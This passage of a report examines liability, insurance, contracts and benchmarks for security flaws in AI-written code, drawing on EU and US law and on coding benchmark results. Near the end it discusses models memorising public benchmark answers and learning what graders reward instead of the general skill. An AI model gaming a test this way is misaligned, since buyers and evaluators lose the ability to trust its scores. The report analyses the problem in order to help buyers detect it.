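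### Are the national laws ready?

All 27 member states are due to have national laws in place by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the date. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and seven that had taken first steps. It found no public progress in the other five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

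Germany has since caught up; its parliament passed the new law in October (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive does not normally create duties between private parties until a state has passed its own law, so people harmed in countries that are late to do so may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

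The finished laws will differ in how they treat latent defects. The directive excuses a manufacturer that proves nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Germany is keeping this defence for most products, while Finland will still not allow it. The defence should rarely help with a missing access check, which is a well-known mistake that a person can find by testing with two accounts. As AI models get better at finding obscure flaws, it will become harder for manufacturers to argue that any flaw was undiscoverable.

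### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, addresses the delay itself. It covers software and hardware that connect to a network or another device. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance page, manufacturers have had to report both attacks that exploit a flaw in their product and severe incidents that affect its security since 11 September 2026.

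| Report | Exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after learning of it | 24 hours after learning of it |
| Full notification | 72 hours after learning of it | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | Within a month |

These reports go to national cybersecurity teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, so buyers learn of problems sooner. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that the duty also covers products sold years ago and products the manufacturer no longer supports.

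But the reporting deadline runs only from when the manufacturer learns of the problem. The Act does not require it to search its old products, so if an attacker has exploited a flaw in secret for thirty months, the manufacturer does not have to report it until somebody tells it about the flaw. A company might even decide not to look, although a customer's complaint or a news story also counts as notice.

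Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* briefing. From then on, manufacturers must design products securely and deal with flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. On the four-year curve, about 71% of flaws surface within five years of being written, so a manufacturer that offered only the minimum support period could leave more than a quarter unrepaired.

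The Act will also make some product liability claims easier to prove. Under Article 10 of the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. From late 2027, a claimant may be able to show that the manufacturer broke a specific security rule instead of arguing about what the public is entitled to expect.

The Act probably does not cover the walking-holiday firm's site, because it does not generally treat an ordinary website as a product. It does cover a firm that sells an app for customers to install. It most likely also covers the maker of an installed coding tool, but the maker's duties concern the security of the tool, not of the code that customers write with it. The firm that deploys the finished software again has the legal duty for it.

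### Warranties and negligence in the United States

In the United States, vendors' terms matter much more. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, adds implied warranties to a sale of goods. It also lets the seller disclaim them with clear wording such as "as is," which the coding-tool vendors use. The warranties may not apply to software at all, because they cover goods, and courts still disagree about whether software is a good, according to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. A court could easily treat an online subscription as a service.

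Where the Code does apply, section 2-725 gives a buyer four years to sue, normally counted from delivery, not from discovery of the defect. The main exception is a warranty that explicitly promises future performance, when the buyer can't discover a breach until the time of that performance. A contract can shorten the four years to as little as one but can't extend them. The booking site's flaw would surface within four years, but the disclaimer would already have removed the warranty.

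A business can sue for negligence even if the warranty was disclaimed, but in most states the economic loss rule stops it from recovering purely financial losses when its real complaint is that a product or service didn't do what the contract promised. The reasoning is that the two sides could have agreed in advance who would bear such losses. Nearly all of the walking-holiday firm's loss is of this kind.

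#### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The most prominent test of these rules for faulty software is Delta Air Lines' suit against CrowdStrike over the July 2024 outage, which led Delta to cancel 7,000 flights. Delta wants about $500 million, but CrowdStrike argues that the contract excludes indirect losses. CrowdStrike also argues that the contract limits any liability to less than $10 million, CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports.

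In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia allowed part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to continue. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) presented the ruling as a win for Delta, which could pursue much of its suit, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented it as a defeat, because Ellerbe rejected Delta's arguments against the economic loss rule. She wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have contracted out of the rule.

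The main surviving claim is for gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that Ellerbe held this allegation, if true, was enough to support the claim. Ellerbe also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass. The ruling decided only that Delta may try to prove its case. The suit then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. No judgment or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026.

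A customer of a coding tool could make the same argument as Delta. A vendor could find many missing access checks by building a few sample sites with its tool and logging in to each with two accounts. A court might find a vendor that never ran such a test grossly negligent, and some vendors' business terms lift the liability cap for gross negligence. But CrowdStrike sent its faulty update straight to Delta's computers, whereas the office manager chose to publish her site. Delta can also justify paying for years of litigation because it hopes to recover hundreds of millions of dollars.

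Insurers may be able to combine claims that are too small for customers to bring individually. In February 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court revived two suits by insurers against Blackbaud, a software company, over their policyholders' losses in a ransomware attack. The court let the insurers seek those losses collectively for breach of contract (Gross, 2026, *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*). The insurers still have to prove the breach, and a vendor that promised nothing about security would be harder to hold liable.

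People who have no contract with the vendor need a court to find that it owed them a duty of care. The IAPP describes a case that followed a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, in which the judge found that Accenture, which ran much of Marriott's technology, owed the hotels' guests a duty, partly because it was closely involved in maintaining the security systems. A vendor that hosts and monitors a customer's app may be in a similar position, but one whose tool wrote some code thirty months ago has a much weaker connection to the people harmed.

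American courts have been more willing to apply product liability law to software when it injures people. The European Law Institute cites a California jury verdict against Meta and YouTube over a platform design that harmed a user, and several suits over suicides. These cases may weaken the assumption that only physical objects are products, but they do little for someone whose address has leaked.

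### Will legislators go further?

Two proposals in the US Senate would change AI liability at the federal level. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm those systems cause. The other proposal, the draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, circulated in March 2026. The European Law Institute considers neither certain to become law. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, has been working on principles for AI liability since 2024 and discussed its second preliminary draft in June 2026.

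In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a second liability law it had proposed, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made evidence easier to obtain, and fault easier to prove, in negligence claims under national law. The withdrawal matters for privacy and financial losses, because those claims can cover some that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. But the proposal would not have created a new right to compensation for them.

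In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president split. The Socialists called the withdrawal a big mistake, and the Greens also wanted AI companies to be liable for harm, as other manufacturers are. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. The debate changed no law, and a new proposal seems unlikely soon because the Commission is trying to cut regulation.

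### The case against wider liability

Vendors that had to pay for more of the harm would raise their prices. In the warranty example, the two tools leave a costly flaw in 1% and 10% of the sites they build. If each flaw does $20,000 of harm to outsiders, full liability would add an average of $200 per site to the cost of the safer tool and $2,000 to the cost of the other. The best argument for liability is that this difference would show up in prices, which buyers can compare even when they can't compare security.

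But unless the vendor could tell the projects apart, somebody building a private stock ledger would also pay the extra $200, although nobody else's data was at risk. Vendors might also refuse to let beginners build anything that stores personal data. This would prevent some leaks, but also many useful sites that would never have leaked any data.

Uncertainty can raise prices more than the harm itself would. *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, by the law firm Jones Day, reports that insurers are already factoring the new rules into premiums and tightening policy conditions. Jones Day advises companies that face these claims, so it has some reason to stress the danger, but insurers do tend to charge more for a risk they can't estimate.

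Small developers may bear the most risk. Januschewsky, a one-person business in Austria, builds its own tools with Claude Code and plans to start testing its first app for other users in mid-December. Anyone who sells an app like this becomes its manufacturer under the directive, with no cap on liability to people the app injures. Anthropic's liability for the same code is doubtful. If courts decide that tool vendors are not component makers, the directive will put the risk on the people least able to check the code or pay for the harm.

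The directive makes some allowance for small companies. A small company that sells a software component to a manufacturer can have the manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from it after paying a victim. This doesn't protect a small company that sells a finished app to the public.

Open-source developers have a stronger exemption. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company that builds such software into its own product takes on the liability for it. Volunteers who maintain a free package therefore face little risk of liability, but they lose the exemption if they supply the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that they use for anything beyond improving the software. It could be hard to decide whether the exemption covers projects that offer a free version alongside paid support.

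Software companies also worry about disclosure. Freshfields warns that courts could compel them to hand over source code under Article 9 of the directive. The directive requires courts to limit disclosure to what is necessary and to protect trade secrets, but Jones Day reports doubts about whether the safeguards in the Dutch draft are strong enough.

The hardest problem is deciding which code is defective. The European Law Institute notes that errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable, whereas a defect in a traditional product is an exception. A rule that made every error a defect would make software impossible to sell at an ordinary price. Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect, which leaves national courts to decide how many errors are too many. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor in Swansea, told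 MLex that it is "difficult enough to prove defectiveness for a normal product," and asked what safety people should expect of a program that learns by itself.

These objections apply most strongly to liability for every flaw, and less to mistakes that the industry has understood for decades and can test for cheaply, such as a page that shows one customer another's booking. A narrower law could make tool vendors liable for a short list of such flaws, but only if they had not run a reasonable check for them. Shavell's analysis supports this kind of rule for firms with few assets, because they can avoid liability altogether by taking the precaution. Vendors would also know in advance what they had to do, which should keep prices down. The injured person would still have to show which tool wrote the faulty page.

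## Can insurance, negotiated contracts and stricter testing do the same?

Courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm. A buyer can act earlier by insuring against a defect, agreeing in advance who pays for it, or testing for it before paying for the software. To substitute for market discipline, a remedy has to make careless code expensive soon after a tool writes it, for somebody who could have prevented the defect.

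### Turning a distant loss into a yearly bill

An insurer charges each customer roughly the loss it expects to cover, plus its own costs and profit. Suppose a leak would cost the walking-holiday firm $200,000, and an insurer puts the chance of a leak in the coming year at 2%. The expected loss is $4,000. If a tester confirmed that customers can't open each other's bookings, and the insurer therefore cut its estimate to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $1,000. The firm would save about $3,000 on this year's premium, before any stranger had tried changing the booking number.

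Insurance can therefore bring the cost of defects forward, but it is less good at shifting that cost to the tool vendor, because the deploying firm pays the premium. The vendor would lose sales only if insurers charged more for software built with its tool than with a rival's, and no insurer appears to do that yet. In 2025 and 2026, insurers were still deciding how far to cover AI.

Most older insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. The law firm Fenwick describes in *The End of ‘Silent AI’* how insurers began to change this, at a different pace for each type of policy.

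| Type of policy | What it mainly covers | Treatment of AI in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data breaches and attacks | Mostly still covered, and some insurers confirm this in writing |
| Technology errors and omissions | Claims that a company's software or service was faulty | Some insurers exclude AI output, others cover listed AI risks |
| General liability | Injury, property damage, libel and similar harms | New standard exclusions, which each insurer may adopt or ignore |
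| Directors and officers | Claims against a company's managers | Several insurers exclude any claim that involves AI |

The general liability exclusions come from Verisk, whose ISO division writes standard forms for American insurers. Three took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (libel, for example) arising out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reprints the definition of generative AI, which includes systems that create code. If AI-written software in a heater started a fire, an insurer using the third form could refuse the manufacturer's claim.

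These exclusions matter less for the booking site than they might seem to, because many general liability policies already leave data breaches to cyber insurance. It is also unclear how many insurers use them. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know the number. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected insurers to adopt them quickly, but thought some would hold back for fear of losing customers or would cover the risk for an extra premium.

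The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for three kinds of policy, including errors and omissions, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. At the software firm with 802 developers, about 90% of code changes carried an AI label, so a policy with that wording might pay for almost no claim about faulty code. Such a firm would have a strong reason to check its code, since it would bear the whole loss, but it could no longer use the premium to estimate how large that loss was likely to be.

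Cyber policies are the most likely to pay for a leak like the booking site's, and they have changed least. In Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, Bretschneider, a specialist, advised companies not to panic about the kinds of AI claims their cyber policies were already meant to cover. This is good for firms that have a policy, but it also means that cyber insurers have to pay for the consequences of AI-written code whether or not they have worked out how to price them.

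New companies have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI risks. Testudo, an underwriter that planned to start at the end of 2025, designed a policy for businesses that use other companies' AI systems. It covers, among other things, financial losses that AI errors cause to third parties. Independent Agent reports that Testudo would not insure the developers of those systems because it considered them covered by existing technology policies. The user of the AI is therefore again the one who pays the new premium.

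A scheme that charges the maker would come closer to market discipline. AgentInsured, a website about AI insurance, describes one in which the AIUC-1 certificate can affect an AI company's own premium and terms. It names the voice company ElevenLabs as the first to take part. A similar scheme could reward a coding-tool vendor for safer code, but a vendor that disclaims nearly all liability for its output has little liability to insure.

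### Why this year's premium misses most slow flaws

Cyber and errors-and-omissions policies usually last a year and typically cover breaches discovered, or claims made, during that year, even if the faulty code is older. Suppose an AI tool leaves a flaw in a program that will cost $100,000 whenever it surfaces. The flaw has a 22% chance of surfacing in the first year, based on the four-year curve for older software. Even an insurer that knew about the flaw would add only about $22,000 to the first premium. The other $78,000 of expected cost would fall in later years, perhaps on a different insurer.

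So the firm pays the premium months before the average loss it covers, a much shorter gap than the full delay. The first insurer also has little reason to offer a large discount for careful coding, because most of the benefit would go to whoever insures the firm later. Once claims begin, it can also refuse to renew the policy or add an exclusion. A ten-year policy would solve this, but the insurer would have to set its price today for code that nobody has watched for ten years.

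Insurers have little experience on which to base such a price. According to the IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, insurers need to see claims over time before they can decide what a policy should cover, and cyber insurance has existed in substantial form for only about 20 years. The record of claims about AI-written code is right-censored, because the slow ones have not arrived yet. AI lawsuits are increasing fast, but McMullin lists most as disputes over intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and statements to investors. Few of those would help an insurer estimate how often a coding assistant leaves out an access check.

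Fenwick adds that insurers worry about harm on a very large scale. A car insurer can rely on its customers not all crashing on the same day, but a mistake that one AI model repeats could bring claims from thousands of websites at once.

Insurers do not have to wait for claims, though. Crissy Field tested more than 34,000 Lovable projects from outside, and an insurer could scan its customers the same way before each renewal. A firm with an open database would then learn of the problem within a year and pay higher premiums until it fixed it. This seems to be the best case for insurance as a form of discipline, and it depends more on the insurer's inspections than on its statistics. Such scans work less well for flaws that can be found only by logging in or reading private code.

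### What can a large buyer negotiate?

Under public terms, the customer bears nearly all the risk of faulty code. A large buyer can often do better by hiring a contractor to deliver finished software, whatever tools the contractor uses. In *AI Deliverables and Liability* (September 2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis, which advises both customers and vendors, suggested that the contractor be responsible for a security flaw in the code as delivered and tested, even if an AI tool introduced it. The customer would be responsible for its own data and instructions, for later changes that it did not retest, and for running the code in an untested environment.

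Morgan Lewis also suggests limits on damages that depend on the type of failure. For an ordinary defect, the contractor first corrects the work, and the contract's general liability cap applies. A separate or higher cap can apply to data protection failures and a few other serious risks.

Suppose the walking-holiday firm had paid a contractor $30,000 for its site, under a contract that capped the contractor's liability at $300,000 for data protection failures and $30,000 for everything else. The contractor uses the same $20 assistant, which leaves out the same check. The contractor could find the omission in ten minutes by logging in with two test accounts, and missing it could cost the contractor up to $300,000. The contract therefore moves the cost to a party that can easily prevent the harm.

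It also makes attribution easier. If both sides keep a copy of the code as delivered, anyone can see thirty months later whether the check was there, without having to work out which tool wrote the page.

The tool vendor still pays almost nothing, because its customer is the contractor, which can recover at most a year's fees. But a contractor builds many sites and repairs them when they fail, so it has a better chance than the office manager of learning which tools leave out access checks. If contractors bear the cost of flaws, they may become the kind of buyer that market discipline requires.

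These contracts also work less well when harm is delayed. Morgan Lewis reports that vendors resist open-ended liability because they consider it out of proportion to their fees, "particularly where damages surface well after delivery." Many contractors will therefore offer a warranty of a few months or a year, which would expire before most slow flaws appear.

Some customers also hold back part of the price, say 10%, until an agreed date, and spend it on repairs if a defect appears first. The customer does not have to sue, and it still has the money if the contractor goes bankrupt. But the sums are small: 10% of the booking site's price is $3,000. With a 22% chance that the flaw surfaces within a year, a one-year holdback adds about $660 to the contractor's expected cost of leaving it in. A thirty-month holdback would add about $1,400, but the contractor would probably raise its price to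 make up for the wait.

### Will any tool vendor stand behind the code?

A bank that spends millions of dollars on a coding tool may obtain promises that the vendor never publishes. Public examples of vendors that warrant their tools' output are hard to find, even among companies that sell tools for finding mistakes. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews code changes and suggests corrections. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2026) promises that the service will work as documented for 30 days, but not that its results will be accurate. CodeRabbit limits its liability to 12 months' fees, with a few exceptions. It relies on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and accepts no responsibility for the quality or security of what another company's system produces.

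The agreement also makes its own terms confidential, so a customer that negotiated a real warranty might be unable to tell anyone. Unlike the public warranties in Grossman's theory, that warranty would not help other buyers choose a tool.

Small buyers have little bargaining power with vendors or insurers. No vendor will negotiate the terms of a $20 subscription, and the office manager used an AI assistant partly because a contractor would have cost far more. The law firm Haynes Boone tells policyholders in *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026) that AI exclusions are negotiable, but that advice is most useful to a company with a risk manager and a broker.

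End users are in an even weaker position. CodeRabbit's agreement excludes third-party beneficiaries, as most commercial contracts do, so a person whose data leaks can't enforce it. End users may still benefit indirectly. If a bank insists on better access checks and the vendor trains its model to write them, the office manager gets the same model. But if the vendor instead adds a review service only for the bank, the walking-holiday firm's customers get nothing.

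### Testing before paying

An acceptance test is a check that software must pass before the customer accepts it. For the booking site, this could be the two-account test. If one customer can open the other's booking, the contractor fixes the page before being paid. If someone thinks to include this test, it reveals the defect thirty months earlier. The contractor, who made the mistake, then bears the cost of the repair, as long as the contract requires it.

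Choosing a coding tool is harder, because the software it will write does not exist yet. Benchmarks help by grading every tool on the same tasks. They can also grade the version on sale today instead of one the vendor has already replaced.

#### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Most coding benchmarks test whether the code works. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) also tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the change into their code. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it is ranking its competitors. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each one.

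*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading system in which each maintainer lists blockers, or faults that would make them reject the change, and lesser points of quality such as readability. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the points it meets. Some checks are ordinary tests, and others limit how many files the tool may touch. If the tool wrote its own tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there would not have caught the bug.

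In one task, the tool had to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. A user would see no difference. But if a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would stay on the screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the model immediately lost its score for a fault that might otherwise have inconvenienced someone two years later.

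Version 2.0, released in October 2026, requires larger changes and has more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution that clears every blocker can still lose points, so the share of acceptable solutions is at least 49.1% and probably somewhat higher.

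A maintainer's decision to merge is only a prediction that the code will be easy to maintain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) points out that the earlier benchmarks it reviews score controlled runs and do not follow accepted code inside real projects. The same is true of FrontierCode. To test the prediction, somebody would have to merge high-scoring and low-scoring solutions into copies of a project and time later changes to each, much as Borg and colleagues did with their recipe program. Still, an experienced maintainer's opinion is probably the best early signal of maintenance cost available to a buyer.

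#### Is the working code also secure?

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the security of AI-written code in October 2026, using 150 real flaws, 115 from the public CVE catalogue and 35 based on flaws in companies' own Java programs. For each flaw, the researchers removed some of the surrounding code and asked an AI agent to write it again, once as a single function, once as a whole file and once as a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code had to do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and whether the original attack succeeded against it.

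The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks, and the worst for 16.4%. For every agent, then, roughly two-thirds or more of the working solutions were open to attack, and a buyer who ran them would have seen nothing wrong.

Agents almost never secured the code when safety depended on an unstated policy. The booking site has that kind of flaw because the office manager never wrote down that customers may see only their own bookings. Agents that took more steps did not write safer code.

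These rates are surely worse than an ordinary user would see, because every task contains a known trap and Wu and colleagues chose the hardest public cases in each language. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* from Veracode, which sells security testing, gives an average pass rate of 56% on Veracode's own tasks and 68% for the best model. The ranking of tools is therefore more useful than the percentage. The models also change quickly, and Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 before Wu and colleagues published.

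### Do vendors compete on these scores?

Vendors have started to cite maintainability results when they promote their models. Anthropic cited FrontierCode when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and again in November. The press also compares vendors on security. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) put Claude and GPT-6 at the top of Veracode's list. A vendor near the bottom of such a list can lose a sale this month over flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years.

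Security scores improved in 2026. Endor Labs, another security company, runs a benchmark based on past flaws in open-source projects, and counts a solution as secure only if it also works. In March, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 led Endor Labs' first table at 17.3%. Compagna (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* that Claude Code with Fable 5.1 had reached 37.4% by September, nearly double the 19.6% of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Progress on this hidden quality was fast, but the scores don't show whether customers' demands caused it.

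The next version fits the gloomier view of the market, because it improved on speed and price, which buyers notice on the first day. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic cut the price by 20% and made the model faster. In Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*, the new model took a median of 1.9 minutes per task, down from 7.2, and cost 72% less to run. Its security score was 36.9%, about the same as before.

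Buyers should also not assume that a model good at finding flaws will avoid writing them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that the two abilities are largely separate. A vendor can advertise record results in finding flaws while its coding tool still omits access checks.

### When models have seen the answers

A benchmark is weaker evidence if the model has learned its answers. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on text that includes public fixes for public flaws. Endor Labs looks for solutions that an agent recalled from training or copied from a project's history, and counts them as failures. The table shows how this changes the security scores that Compagna reports.

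| Model in Claude Code | Secure, recalled fixes included | Secure, recalled fixes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31.8% | 19.6% |
| Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |

Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.1 in the first column but worse in the second, so a buyer who saw only the raw scores would have chosen the wrong tool.

A public test becomes less informative as models memorise more of it, even if recalled answers are removed. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions by Fable 5.2 and 17 by Fable 5.1. Its percentages imply about 179 scored tasks, of which Fable 5.2 solved 66 securely. If all 63 removed solutions were among those tasks, Fable 5.2 wrote secure code for 66 of the 116 it had not memorised, or 57%. The same calculation for Fable 5.1 gives about 41%. Fable 5.2 may therefore have improved a good deal after all, or the tasks it had not memorised may have been easier.

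Cognition keeps its tasks private for this reason. But developers can still train models on similar tasks, and those models may learn what the graders reward without learning to write maintainable code in general. Comparing the two latest versions of FrontierCode gives some idea of how well the earlier scores carried over to new tasks.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
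| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2, one of Cognition's own models, ranked third of eight on the old version and sixth on the new one. It could have dropped because it was tuned to the old tasks or because it handles larger changes poorly. Either way, a buyer comparing tools on version 1.1 would have thought they were much more alike than they were.

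Training to a test is harmless if the test covers everything the buyer wants. A model that learns to add an access check to every page because a benchmark rewards it has improved. Training to the test becomes a problem when the model learns to pass only the 150 cases, and testing it on new tasks is the only reliable way to find out whether it has.

A company with its own history of security flaws can easily create new test tasks. A bank could take twenty flaws it has already repaired in its private code, remove the repaired sections, and ask each tool to write them again. Before signing a contract, it could run the tests from the original repairs to see which tools repeat the mistakes. It might have to keep the results to itself, since vendors such as CodeRabbit forbid customers to disclose them. The office manager has no such history, so she depends on public scores, or on a vendor that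 runs the two-account test without being asked.
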